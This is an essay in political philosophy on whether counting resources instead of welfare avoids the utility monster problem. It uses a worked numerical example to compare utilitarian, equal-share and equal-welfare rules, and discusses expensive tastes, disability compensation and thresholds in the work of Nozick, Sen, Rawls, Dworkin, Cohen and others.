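# Whether counting resources instead of welfare solves the utility monster problem

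## The utility monster and the proposal to count resources instead

A utility monster is an imaginary being that gets far more welfare from resources than others lose by giving them up. The philosopher Robert Nozick used it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to object to utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should produce the most total welfare possible. If such a being existed, utilitarianism would apparently require everyone else to give it nearly everything.

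One natural reply is to count what people hold, such as money, food and medical care, instead of how much good it does them. How much the monster enjoys its meals would then seem not to matter. Economists and political philosophers have proposed many rules of this kind, often for reasons largely unrelated to the utility monster. The rules differ a good deal in how they treat someone who benefits unusually much or unusually little from a share.

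### The 1974 case

Nozick describes the monster in two sentences in the middle of a discussion of animals. Just before them, he sets out utilitarian reasoning as a table. Each row is a policy, each column is an individual creature, and each entry is the net happiness that the policy would bring that creature. The utilitarian picks the row with the highest sum. Every column has the same weight, which is the sense in which the theory treats everyone equally. But nothing limits the size of the entries in a column. If one creature's entries rise sharply whenever somebody else's fall slightly, the row with the highest sum will be the one in which everybody else ends up "in the monster's maw". Perhaps people are also "utility devourers" with respect to animals.

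Richard Yetter Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021) separates several complaints that tend to get mixed up. Two of them, that utilitarianism asks too much of people in general and that taking things from their owners violates rights, arise without any monster. The monster adds the apparent absurdity of letting one individual's interests outweigh those of everyone else combined. To isolate that problem, Chappell imagines resources that nobody owns yet and asks only how to divide them.

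A standard reply, which Chappell traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that the monster may not be possible, because there may be a limit to how well any single life can go. If a being converts resources into welfare very efficiently but soon reaches that limit, it needs few resources, and a welfare-maximising rule then has no reason to give it more. A real monster would therefore have to convert resources at an extraordinary rate and have no limit on its welfare.

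Chappell avoids the ceiling by starting the creature in agony, since the badness of accumulated suffering has no plausible cap. If the resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this creature a year of torture, Chappell finds it very plausible that the creature should get the whole unowned pile. On this view, much of the hostility to the original monster comes from its already being well off, although giving priority to the badly off allows for a creature so miserable that its claims never run out. Anyone who shares Chappell's reaction to the suffering creature has reason to be a little wary of the resource proposal, because a rule that does not take welfare into account also ignores agony.

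### Three people and 132 units

In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen considers what he calls the pure distribution problem, which is how to divide a cake of fixed size among people who each want more of it. Each extra slice adds less to a person's welfare than the last. A small numerical example makes the rival rules easy to compare.

There are 132 units to divide among Ben, Ana and Mona. A person with *x* units has welfare equal to the square root of *kx*, where *k* is the person's conversion rate, or how much he or she gets out of a unit. Ben, a poor converter, has a rate of 2, Ana has a rate of 3, and Mona, an efficient converter, has a rate of 6.

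The rule that maximises total welfare shares resources in proportion to conversion rates. One extra unit raises a person's welfare by about ½√(*k*/*x*). If that gain were higher for Mona than for Ben, moving a little from Ben to Mona would raise the total, so at the maximum the gain, and therefore *k*/*x*, must be the same for all three. The rates add up to 11 and there are 132 units, so each person gets 12 times their rate, which is 24 units for Ben, 36 for Ana and 72 for Mona.

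An equal split gives each of them 44 units. Equal welfare requires the conversion rate *k* times the share *x* to be the same for everyone, so shares are inversely proportional to conversion rates. The inverses are a half, a third and a sixth, a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1, so Ben gets 66 units, Ana 44 and Mona 22. Each then has a welfare of about 11.5.

Now turn Mona into a monster by raising her rate to 600. Or put her back at 6 and cut Ben's rate to 0.02, so that he gets almost nothing out of a unit. The shares, for Ben, Ana and Mona in that order, come out like this:

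| Rule | Rates 2, 3 and 6 | Mona's rate raised to 600 | Ben's rate cut to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 24, 36, 72 | 0.4, 0.7, 130.9 | 0.3, 43.9, 87.8 |
| Equal shares | 44, 44, 44 | 44, 44, 44 | 44, 44, 44 |
| Equal welfare | 66, 44, 22 | 79.0, 52.7, 0.3 | 130.7, 0.9, 0.4 |

Maximising total welfare gives Mona, the monster, 99 percent of the stock. If her welfare could not rise above 20, she would reach that level with two-thirds of a unit, and Ben and Ana would divide the rest. Equalising welfare gives the efficient Mona only a quarter of a unit, but Ben becomes the monster. He takes 130.7 units, yet his welfare rises only from 0.9 under the equal split to 1.6, while Ana's falls from 11.5 and Mona's from 16.2 to the same level. Giving priority to the person with the lowest welfare leads to the same division here.

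The equal split stays the same in both cases because it ignores conversion rates. How serious a drawback this is depends on the rates. With the original three, total welfare is less than 3 percent below the largest possible. With Mona's rate at 600, the shortfall is about 35 percent, which a utilitarian will mind and most other people perhaps won't. With Ben's rate at 0.02, he has less than a tenth of Ana's welfare and gets no extra resources, which is much harder to dismiss.

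Sen's case is less exotic than Nozick's and doesn't require a monster. A disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. The utilitarian rule gives the wizard more income, so the disabled person has less income and also gets less utility from it. In the square-root example, half the welfare from every share means a quarter of the conversion rate, so if only these two were dividing the stock, the wizard would take four-fifths of it and end up four times as well off. The same mechanism, applied to ordinary differences between people, produces the 24, 36 and 72 above. Sen notes that a person can be worse off overall and still gain more than others from an extra unit, in which case even the utilitarian rule favours that person. The problem arises when someone is worse off and also gains less from an extra unit. If everybody had the same conversion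 rate, all three rules would give 44 each, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity".

Both rules that go wrong in the table are forms of welfarism, the view that only people's welfare levels matter in ranking distributions. Both also depend on interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person is better off than another or gains more. Maximising the total requires comparing gains (does Mona get more out of this unit than Ben?), while equalising welfare requires comparing levels (is Ben worse off than Mona?). The equal split requires neither, and many of its supporters see this as its main attraction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* holds that in a liberal setting there is no basis for comparing one individual's wellbeing with another's, so it omits both utilitarianism and equality of welfare from its survey.

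In the 1930s, though, the economists John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor wanted to judge policies without the comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* recounts that this left them with little more than the Pareto principle, which counts a change as an improvement if it is better for everyone. In the example, once all 132 units are distributed, any change takes units from one person to give to another. The principle therefore gives no grounds for objecting to either 44 units each or all 132 for Mona.

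One could trivially remove the monster by defining the welfare numbers as measures of how much each person's claims ought to count, but this move should be ruled out. A rate of 600 would then mean that Mona's claims deserve enormous weight, and there would be nothing wrong with giving her 130.9 units. Sen grants that this route to utilitarianism meets little resistance, "mainly because it says so little". The monster is a problem only if *k* describes some fact about Mona that does not already settle what she should have.

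### What "counting resources" can mean

A resource-based objective judges a distribution by what people hold, not by how well off it makes them. The simplest one is an equal split. With several goods, an equal split is wasteful when tastes differ, because someone who hates fish gets as much fish as everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative economics describes a standard fix, which is to give everyone the same budget and let them trade in a competitive market. Under the usual assumptions, nobody will then prefer anyone else's bundle to their own, and no further change could help one person without hurting another. This method uses each person's own ranking of bundles and never compares one person's welfare with another's.

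Another proposal, a compensation rule, gives larger shares to people with greater measured need, such as someone who must spend much of their income on medicine. Ben's position in the table shows the motive for this, and hardly anyone thinks that need should never count. But the shares now depend on something about the person as well as on the size of the stock, and the way need is measured matters a great deal.

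In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls judged people's positions by primary goods, which are things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Comparing bundles of these goods requires an index, a single number that comes from giving each good a weight. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the people who are worst off by that measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) gives the example of paying surgeons triple, which is acceptable if too few people would train as surgeons otherwise and the worst off need surgeons too. With one good and a fixed stock, incentives cannot increase the total, so the principle gives 44 each.

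So the difference principle, like the equal split, is immune to the utility monster, but it also ignores differences in people's needs. Sen points out that it gives a disabled person neither more nor less on account of the disability. He sees an element of "fetishism" in this, because it treats goods themselves as the advantage when advantage lies in a relation between goods and people. An index of goods might do quite well if people were very similar, but they differ in health, climate, working conditions and even body size, and these differences are too common to set aside as rare exceptions.

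The remaining family of rules maximises a total, or a weighted total, of resources, and it gives the least protection. The American jurist Richard Posner defended a nearly pure form of the resource proposal, wealth maximisation, as a foundation for legal decisions, and held that the utility monster has no place in such a system. Yet in the example the total is 132 units whoever holds them, so under a rule that maximises the total, an equal split and giving everything to Mona are equally good.

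Weighting people's units makes the problem worse. Suppose the rule adds up everyone's units but counts each of Mona's as 1.01 and each of the others' as 1. Every unit then adds slightly more to the weighted total if Mona gets it, so she gets all 132. The utilitarian rule gave her 130.9 units only at a conversion rate of 600. Here a one percent advantage is enough to give her everything, because the rule counts her hundredth unit as much as her first.

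A plain total of resources can also depend on an assumption about welfare. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) notes that adding up everyone's consumption is what a utilitarian would do if each person's utility rose linearly with consumption. Using the total to measure social welfare therefore assumes that a unit is worth the same to everybody, rich or poor. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative economics, a rise in national income reflects a rise in social welfare only under stringent assumptions, most conspicuously that the distribution of income is already the best one. The entry also warns about rules that allow a change whenever the winners could compensate the losers in money, whether or not they do. Such rules favour the rich, who can offer more money for what they want even if they get no unusual pleasure from it. Victor Dorokhin (2026), in a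 chapter on Posner in *Law, Morality and Economics*, also counts the inability to deal with distributive justice among the central weaknesses of Posner's theory.

### Hiding the problem or solving it

The utilitarian rule makes Mona a monster because it distributes resources by comparing welfare and lets one person receive the whole stock. These two features are separate, and a resource rule can still have either one.

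Suppose a public agency hands out the 132 units in proportion to a needs score, and Ben, Ana and Mona score 3, 2 and 1. Their shares are 66, 44 and 22, exactly the equal-welfare division. If the assessors set the scores by working out how many units each person needs to reach the same standard of living, the agency is equalising welfare, even though its regulations refer only to units and scores. If Ben's rate fell to 0.02 and the assessors scored everyone again, he would collect 130.7 units. A rule can also depend on a welfare comparison if it makes allowance for people whose preferences take more resources to satisfy, or if it uses an index whose weights are based on how much good each item does people. One way to check is to hold the stock and the population fixed, change one person's conversion rate, and see whether the shares change. If they do, the rule depends on a welfare comparison,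 even if its text never mentions one, and its defenders need to explain how they make that comparison.

The other check is to raise whatever the rule responds to (a score, a weight, a willingness to pay) as far as possible for one agent and see how much of the stock that agent ends up with. The weighted total fails this check even if nobody involved has considered welfare.

A rule can fail one check and pass the other. Suppose the agency divides half the stock equally and the other half by needs score. Ben's 0.02 now gets him about 87 units, and no score, however extreme, could get him more than 88. That rule still depends on a welfare comparison, which someone should have to defend, but nobody can take the whole stock. The bare equal split passes both checks as long as the number of claimants stays fixed. Digital minds able to copy themselves would break that condition. Shulman and Bostrom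 (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that most reasonable non-utilitarian views are open to utility monsters to some degree.

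## Expensive tastes

Suppose that Ana, whose conversion rate was 3 in the earlier example, develops a passion for fine wine. Cheaper drink no longer does much for her, and her rate falls to 1. Ben and Mona stay at 2 and 6, and there are still 132 units to divide. Ana now has an expensive taste, a preference that takes unusually many resources to bring its holder to an ordinary level of satisfaction. The shares for Ben, Ana and Mona change like this:

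| Rule | Ana's rate at 3 | Ana's rate down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 24, 36, 72 | 29.3, 14.7, 88 |
| Equal shares | 44, 44, 44 | 44, 44, 44 |
| Equal welfare | 66, 44, 22 | 39.6, 79.2, 13.2 |

Ana, like Ben when his rate fell to 0.02, is the utility monster in reverse. A rule that equalises welfare gives her more because each unit adds so little to her welfare. Her share under that rule rises by 35 units, 26 from Ben and 9 from Mona, and the common level of welfare drops from 11.5 to 8.9. The utilitarian rule cuts her share by more than half. The equal split does not change with her new taste, as it did not change with Mona's rate of 600. Under it, Ana's welfare falls from 11.5 to 6.6, and nobody else gains or loses anything.

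The economist Kenneth Arrow described the same reversal in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). A person who, for psychological or physical reasons, gets little pleasure from anything may well be the worst off in society. A policy that gives priority to the worst off must then focus on that person, even though the extra income does them little good.

### Claret and plovers' eggs

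Rawls's index of primary goods avoids this result, but it has a drawback that Arrow illustrated with two diners. One is satisfied with water and soy flour. The other is desperate without plovers' eggs and claret made before the insect pest phylloxera ruined France's vineyards in the nineteenth century. If their incomes are the same, Rawls has to count them as equally well off, however miserable the second one is.

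Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He accepts that primary goods do nothing special for the second person, but argues that this is not an objection by itself. A critic would also have to show that it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for their preferences and to expect them to manage on their share. Rawls thinks that calling this unreasonable would mean regarding citizens as "passive carriers of desires", when they have some part in forming what they want.

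The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, finds it hard to reconcile Rawls's view that people should bear the cost of their expensive tastes with what Rawls wrote about hard work. Rawls doubted that extra effort should earn extra reward, because people's willingness to try depends partly on their natural abilities and circumstances, and nobody can separate out the part they deserve credit for. Rawls would therefore give people no reward for effort they are partly responsible for, but make them bear the full cost of expensive tastes they are also only partly responsible for.

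Rawls could answer that an equal share isn't a penalty, since Ana still has her 44 units and has lost nothing that belonged to her. But this answer works only if 44 units was the right amount for her, which someone who wants to equalise welfare denies.

### Louis's fair share

In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to show that even a defender of equal welfare has to rely on some independent standard of a fair share. His example is Louis, who cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and ancient claret because he thinks it will make his life better in some way. Louis then needs more money than before to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Equality of welfare requires everyone else to contribute the extra money, but most people, including most egalitarians, think they shouldn't have to.

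Dworkin doubts that Louis's choice to develop expensive tastes is enough on its own to justify refusing him extra money. Louis was trying to live well, as other people do, and a society that equalises welfare ordinarily pays whatever it costs to bring each person up to the common level. Dworkin thinks that justifying the refusal requires showing that Louis would be taking more than his fair share. That share can't be the amount that gives him equal welfare, because that is the amount he is asking for. Dworkin concludes that it must be an equal share of resources.

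He makes a related argument about the aim of giving people equally little to regret about how their lives have gone. Anyone can regret not owning a vineyard, but the only things it is reasonable to regret lacking are those a fair share would have provided. So we again have to define a fair share first, before we can compare people's reasonable regrets.

Cohen's reply seems logically right. Dworkin has shown that a defender of equal welfare needs a further account of fair shares, but that account needn't be about resources. It could say that shares are fair when they give people equal opportunities for welfare. Arneson (1989) developed this view in *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare*. On his account, each person faces something like a decision tree, with branches for the lives open to them, and justice requires the trees to offer equivalent prospects of satisfying one's preferences.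 If two people then end up at different levels of welfare because one of them gambled, was careless or cultivated an expensive taste, nobody owes the worse-off person anything.

In the example, Arneson's rule would set shares by the rates people had before anyone chose to change them, which gives Ben 66 units, Ana 44 and Mona 22. Ana could have reached a welfare of 11.5 like the others, but she gets 6.6 because she prefers wine, and the rule does not compensate her for the difference.

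Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, reaches the same conclusion in a different way. A welfare-based theory can treat some sources of welfare as suspect, possibly including expensive tastes. It first finds the best division after adjusting everyone's welfare for the suspect part. It then rules out any division that leaves somebody worse off, in actual welfare, than this one would. If Ana's new taste is suspect, the first step again gives 66, 44 and 22, and Ana can't have 79.2 units because that would leave Ben and Mona worse off. Her taste could still count in favour of giving her a case of good claret that nobody else wanted.

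So refusing to compensate Louis is not a special merit of counting resources. People like him may also be rarer than the literature suggests. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, asks whether the case deserves so much worry, pointing out that choosing an expensive taste is on its face irrational. Ana's numbers support this, since her welfare falls under all three rules, even the one that nearly doubles her share. Louis does have a reason to choose such a taste, because he cares about something other than his level of satisfaction. People who change their tastes to collect compensation are a separate problem.

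Ben's case shows the problem with Arneson's rule. Nobody supposes that he chose his rate of 2, so he gets 66 units. If his rate had been 0.02 from birth, because nothing within ordinary reach gave him any satisfaction, he would get 130.7. Equal opportunity for welfare rules out extra resources for people who make themselves hard to satisfy, but it does not limit how much goes to someone who is hard to satisfy through no choice of their own.

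### Tastes as bad luck

Cohen thinks that people like Ben have a claim. He thinks a large part of the egalitarian aim is to remove the influence of brute luck, which is luck that does not come from an avoidable gamble. People can be unlucky in their tastes as well as in their wealth and health. Cohen would reject Louis's claim, but only because Louis deliberately cultivated his taste.

Cohen's own example involves Fred, who loves fishing and can easily afford it, and Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. By Dworkin's standard the two are equal, since Paul also has the money to go fishing. Cohen thinks an egalitarian should subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure facilities.

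Cohen adds that fishing may be cheap only because so many people want to fish, which lets manufacturers make the tackle in bulk. If photography were the popular hobby, Fred would have the expensive taste, even though neither man had changed. Popularity can also raise prices. Pomona College course notes on Dworkin give the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan that costs as much as a large ranch in Wyoming. Land in Manhattan is limited, so a taste for living there becomes more expensive as more people share it.

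Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, gives an example with prices. Steve and Harry have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and only 1 from a hamburger, while Harry's tastes are the reverse. With steak at £10 and hamburgers at £2, Steve can buy 10 units of welfare and Harry 50. When Steve acquired his taste, steak also cost £2, so he could have had 50 too. If the resource in the running example is money, the conversion rate *k* depends partly on market prices. It therefore can't be determined from a person's psychology alone, and it can fall if, for example, a bad harvest raises prices.

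Dworkin and Cohen draw opposite conclusions from this. Dworkin holds that shares can be compared only through prices. If everyone starts with equal purchasing power, the price of a thing reflects how much other people want it, and a responsible person "forms his ambitions with a sense of their cost to others". Steve pays more for steak because others give up more when he eats it. This argument is strong where supply is fixed, but weaker for Paul, whose photography is expensive because too few people share his hobby. He would benefit if more people wanted to take photographs.

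Cohen thinks the bad luck often lies in a taste's price. A lover of difficult music usually doesn't wish to be rid of the taste. He would choose it again, but would prefer it to be cheap. In a 2004 essay, *Expensive Taste Rides Again*, Cohen dropped the view that people must always pay for tastes they chose. As Knight recounts, he distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes that rest on a judgement that something is worth having. People identify with tastes of the second kind, and to expect them not to have developed these tastes, or to give them up, is to ask them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them". Cohen would still refuse to compensate someone who welcomed the high price, as a snob might.

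Knight argues that this view would compensate almost everyone with an expensive taste. People who choose to acquire a taste almost always act on some judgement, even if it is only that one should try new things. Someone who lets dice decide what to drink is acting on a judgement about how to live. If it is unreasonable to expect people to go against their judgements, all of them qualify for compensation, and so, it seems, does Louis, who cultivated his taste to live better. The few who act on pure impulse seem even less responsible for the result. Cohen's position then comes very close to plain equality of welfare. Dworkin had already made that objection to the 1989 version, arguing that people cultivate tastes only because of other tastes they didn't cultivate. Knight would prefer to say that a person's judgements may reduce their responsibility, to a degree that depends on the case.

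This matters for the reverse monster because each new excuse lets more people claim extra resources. Cohen limits these claims by allowing other values to restrict equality. He accepts that meeting needs that take a lot of resources could lower everyone else's welfare too much, but he denies that this is an egalitarian reason to stop. On his view, a concern for equality alone would not prevent Ben from taking 130.7 units.

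Cohen counts resources as an advantage alongside welfare, and this affects how he treats efficient converters. Jude, another of Dworkin's characters, starts with very modest desires, then reads Hemingway and acquires a taste for bullfights. He now needs more money to reach an average level of welfare, but still less than other people need. Under Arneson's rule he stays poor, because he could have kept his modest desires. Under an equal split he gets a full share. Cohen would give Jude the money for a trip to Spain but still expect him to accept somewhat less than the normal income, because he is lucky enough to get a lot out of a little. This seems a sensible compromise, but it requires some way of weighing resources against welfare. Cohen admits that he has no systematic way to do this and says he is uncomfortable about winning the argument without one.

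### Burdensome convictions

People who are worse off because of a preference they did not choose do not always regard this as bad luck. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, gives the example of religion. People's religion depends heavily on where they grew up, and some religions are onerous or make their members feel guilty. A society that equalised welfare would have to treat the guilt as a ground for compensation. Scanlon finds this "distinctly odd". Believers hold their convictions because they think them right, so they cannot also regard the burdens as a misfortune for which others owe them money. Compensation might also destroy the point of the burdens.

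The example is a problem for Cohen's view as well as for simple equality of welfare. Cohen concedes that most believers didn't choose their religion any more than they chose their native language, so he can't dismiss them as he dismissed Louis. Instead, he amends his principle to say that society should compensate people for disadvantages they did not choose and would choose not to suffer. Devout people who feel guilty believe they ought to feel that way, and would not choose to lose the feeling. The music lover, however, would gladly do without the ticket prices, which have nothing to do with what makes the music good.

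A single religion can produce costs of both kinds. Cohen sees nothing strange in a poor or lame believer asking for the fare to a pilgrimage. Someone whose religion requires an expensive monument might also have a claim to help, unless the religion requires it *because* it is expensive, since the expense is then part of the commitment. Scanlon had earlier used the monument to argue a different point, that a person's willingness to go without a decent diet to build one doesn't make their claim to help with it as strong as a claim to help with food.

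Cohen's amendment handles the guilty believer, but Scanlon also has a positive proposal that is more useful to a defender of resources. The justification for any list of resources must appeal to people's needs and interests, but it need not appeal to their total satisfaction. People with very different preferences share general interests in food, shelter, education and the opportunity to follow their religious convictions. Society can serve the religious interest by protecting believers from discrimination and leaving them free to worship and publish. If it distributes those protections fairly, how much satisfaction each person gets from a religion is not a matter for public policy.

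### Whether the refusal hides a welfare comparison

Calling a taste "expensive" involves comparing people's welfare, because it means that the holder has trouble reaching an ordinary level of welfare. But only those who want to compensate Ana have to make that comparison. An agency that gives everyone 44 units can refuse her more without knowing her conversion rate, so refusing all such claims doesn't implicitly rely on measuring welfare.

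It does need a defence, and responsibility can mean two things here. It can mean control, in the sense that Ana could have avoided the taste or could now get rid of it. In that case the agency has to sort the tastes people chose from those they didn't, and then decide how much to compensate people for the unchosen ones. The natural measure of what those people have lost is welfare, so this kind of responsibility brings back the welfare comparisons for everyone who qualifies for compensation. Cohen accepts this, and accepts that egalitarians may end up "to our necks in the free will problem". Venezia, a philosopher who examines Rawls's arguments for primary goods, concludes in *Bienes sociales primarios versus utilidad* that the point about responsibility for one's ends supports a welfare standard.

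Responsibility can also mean a division of labour, in which society provides fair shares and individuals fit their plans to them. This view does not require that Ana chose her taste. According to Cohen, Rawls moved somewhat towards it in a later reply to Arrow, putting less emphasis on people's control over their tastes and more on the appropriateness of holding them accountable. This version needs no comparison of welfare, and it is the better defence of a resource rule. It is also harsher, because Paul has to live with his bad luck.

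Dworkin makes an exception for cravings, which are tastes that people wish they didn't have because they interfere with their lives and bring frustration or pain. He treats cravings as handicaps that deserve compensation. Cohen asks which part of this description justifies the compensation. If it is the frustration and pain, Dworkin is compensating for low welfare. If it is the wish to be rid of the craving, then an addict who has never reflected on the craving gets nothing, which seems unfair.

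Cold weather raises the same difficulty without any addiction. Some people need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to feel as warm as others do in a light jacket. Technically they have an expensive taste, but hardly anyone would put them in the same category as Louis. Someone who follows Scanlon could add warmth to the list of shared interests and give everyone enough fuel to keep a room at 18 degrees, which an official can check with a thermometer, without asking how anybody feels. But the people who feel the cold most would still be cold at 18 degrees, and to give them the right amount of extra fuel, the official would have to find out how uncomfortable they are.

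## Adjusting shares for disability and need

Equal shares are a problem when some people need more than others to do the same things. People who need extra fuel to keep warm are a mild case, and Arneson gives a more serious one. Smith and Jones have much the same aims and talents, but Smith is severely disabled and needs expensive crutches. With equal shares, Smith spends most of his on the crutches, while Jones can spend all of his on his aims. The answer to Louis, that people should fit their plans to their share, does not work here. Arneson thinks it wildly implausible to hold people who cannot use their legs responsible for acquiring a full set of aims for which legs don't matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, philosophers have most often treated disability as a paradigm of the unchosen disadvantage that distributive justice should address.

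Arrow gives the example of a person with haemophilia, who in 1973 needed about $4,000 worth of clotting treatment a year to be anywhere near as safe from bleeding as other people. He asks whether equal incomes would make this person equal to others. If not, Rawls would have to add health to his list of primary goods, and someone would then have to decide how much wealth a given improvement in health is worth.

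The simplest case looks manageable. Suppose Ben has haemophilia but otherwise converts resources as well as Ana and Mona do, and his treatment costs 12 of the 132 units. The agency pays for the treatment first and then divides the other 120 units equally, giving each person 40. It doesn't need to know how happy the treatment makes Ben, and his extra claim can't exceed the treatment's price. But suppose 12 units prevent most of the bleeding and another 30 would prevent nearly all the rest. The agency then has to decide whether Ben's extra safety is worth 10 units from each of the three, which is the trade-off Arrow had in mind.

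### What goods do for people

Sen argues that goods matter because of what people can do with them. He proposes comparing people's basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, meet their nutritional needs and take part in community life. Rawls had defended leaving disabilities out at first because he thought hard cases distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replies that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

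Sen's best example is a disabled man who is perfectly content, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition or expects a reward in the afterlife. He has the same income as everyone else, so Rawls's index shows no disadvantage. He is as happy as everyone else, so equal welfare gives him nothing extra, and since money does little for his happiness, the utilitarian rule gives him less. Anyone who still thinks he should have a wheelchair must have a reason other than his goods or satisfaction, and Sen says the reason is that he can't move about.

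Thomas Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, narrows the dispute to whether a public standard of justice should take account of the different rates at which people convert resources into functionings, meaning valuable activities and states such as being well nourished. Capability theorists think it should, and "resourcists" such as Pogge think it should not. Kelleher (2013), in *Capabilities versus Resources*, points out that resourcists can admit that the disabled person is worse off and deny only that distributive justice requires others to make up the difference. On their view, justice is about sharing what people produce together. If three children make a flute together, they have equal claims to use it, even if only one can play. Pogge allows that there may also be stringent duties of humanity or solidarity towards people in poor health.

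Kelleher objects that the flute example shows only that contributing is one source of claims, and that there may be others. In any case, calling the duty one of solidarity does not reduce the cost of the treatment, so a society that accepts the duty still has to decide how much to spend on Ben.

### Scaling shares by conversion rate

The agency could compensate Ben fully by measuring each person's conversion rate *k* and making shares proportional to 1/*k*. Someone who gets half as much out of a unit would then receive twice as many units. With the original rates, Ben would get 66 units, Ana 44 and Mona 22.

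These are the equal-welfare shares again. Full compensation produces them whatever the rates are, because scaling by 1/*k* makes *k* times the share the same for everyone, so it is the same rule as equal welfare. The agency therefore needs to compare welfare levels, which counting resources was supposed to make unnecessary.

Adjusting shares also requires knowing more than who converts resources better. If welfare were *k* times the square root of a person's share, equal welfare would require shares in proportion to 1/*k*², and Ben, Ana and Mona would get 84.9, 37.7 and 9.4 units. So the right amount of compensation depends on how quickly each person's welfare rises with extra resources. The economist John Roemer later proved a much more general theorem about resource equality turning into welfare equality in this way.

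### The bottomless pit

The table shows what happens if Ben's rate falls while Ana's and Mona's stay at 3 and 6. The second column gives the number of units he would need to reach his original welfare of 11.5. The other two columns give the results of full compensation when only 132 units exist.

| Ben's rate | Units he needs for a welfare of 11.5 | His share of the 132 units | Welfare of each person |
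|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 66 | 11.5 |
| 0.2 | 660 | 120 | 4.9 |
| 0.02 | 6,600 | 130.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.002 | 66,000 | 131.9 | 0.5 |

Ben's claim grows tenfold each time the rate falls to a tenth. The claim has no upper limit, so only the size of the stock limits what he receives.

Arrow describes a medical procedure that keeps people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and costs so much that it reduces everyone else to poverty. A rule that gives absolute priority to the worst off would apparently require it. The sizes of people's gains and losses make no difference under such a rule. As Sen shows, it ranks welfare levels of 3 and 2 above levels of 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above levels of 4 and 1. The number of people who lose also makes no difference, whether it is one or a billion.

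Rawls answered that such cases will not occur in practice, because in a well-ordered economy the prospects of the better off and the worst off rise together. Arrow found this hard to believe, since a government can easily help the rich at the expense of the poor by cutting top tax rates and welfare payments at the same time. If everyone's prospects did rise together, maximising total welfare would also lead to the same policies as Rawls's principle.

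In *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, the philosopher Sophia Wong tries to extend Rawls's theory to people with severe cognitive disabilities. She adds a principle, which takes priority over Rawls's own, that society must give everyone access to whatever they need to develop the capacities for exercising their basic rights. This leads to what she calls the "Bottomless Pit" problem: if some people will never develop those capacities no matter how much society spends, it could exhaust its resources before it spends on anything else.

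Wong replies that the problem depends on two assumptions, that help is unlikely to succeed and that whatever one person gets is lost to others. Both are often false. Doctors once predicted that infants with Down syndrome would never learn to walk, talk or dress themselves, and many who grew up with their families have done far more than that. A classroom with clearer signs and quieter areas for disabled pupils may help the other pupils too. An organ for transplant, however, can go to only one patient. Wong accepts that it would be fruitless to demand that society exhaust its resources, but she concludes that a just society may be shockingly expensive and that the cost is irrelevant. That is a reason to pay a lot, but it leaves Ana and Mona with no idea how much they would have to pay.

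McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, suggests that the usual arguments for compensation may not apply to people with congenital impairments so severe that they are almost entirely unresponsive to their surroundings. If he is right, some of the largest claims disappear. But it would be odd for a claim to grow with the severity of an impairment until it took nearly all the resources, and then vanish if the impairment were slightly worse.

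### Where to stop

Many egalitarians therefore prefer to set a threshold, guarantee that everyone reaches it, and ignore differences above it. Suppose the threshold is being nourished well enough to work, and that Ben needs 30 units to reach it, Ana 20 and Mona 10. The agency hands out those 60 units first and splits the other 72 equally, so the final shares are 54, 44 and 34. Ben gets 10 more than an equal share because of his need, regardless of how much he enjoys his food.

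If Ben comes to need 102 units to reach the standard, the three guarantees will use up the entire stock, and if he needs more, the agency can't meet them all. A threshold limits how much the agency gives to people who can reach it with a moderate amount of resources, but Wong's problem concerns people who can't. The agency could instead try to bring as many people as possible up to the standard. Once it could no longer bring Ben up to it, his need would give him no extra claim.

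Whether a threshold involves comparing welfare depends on how the agency defines it. A nutritionist can work out how much food keeps Ben fit for work without knowing how he feels. Similarly, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose view Kelleher discusses, sets the threshold at what people need to function as equal citizens in a democracy. Guaranteeing a reasonably satisfying life, by contrast, would require the agency to judge how satisfying people's lives are.

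Kelleher thinks thresholds of this kind focus too much on the recipients. He finds an alternative in Sen's work on human rights, in which people owe others a sufficient degree of concern and can fully discharge that duty while some pressing needs remain unmet. How much concern is sufficient depends on the other claims on a society's time and money. Pogge would find this too vague for an enforceable duty. Kelleher answers that societies have drink-driving laws even though no sharp line separates the risks of driving sober from those of driving drunk. Kelleher's standard keeps Ben from taking everything, but it doesn't specify how many units the agency should give him.

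A cap limits how much of the others' shares can go to Ben. Suppose the agency compensates only for needs on an official list and never gives anyone more than 66 units. If Ben's rate falls to 0.02, he gets 66 units, and Ana and Mona can keep their 44 and 22. Without the cap, all three would have a welfare of 1.6. With it, Ben has about 1.1 and Ana and Mona have 11.5 each. This is a strong case for the cap, but it depends on weighing Ben's small loss against the others' large gains, as a utilitarian would.

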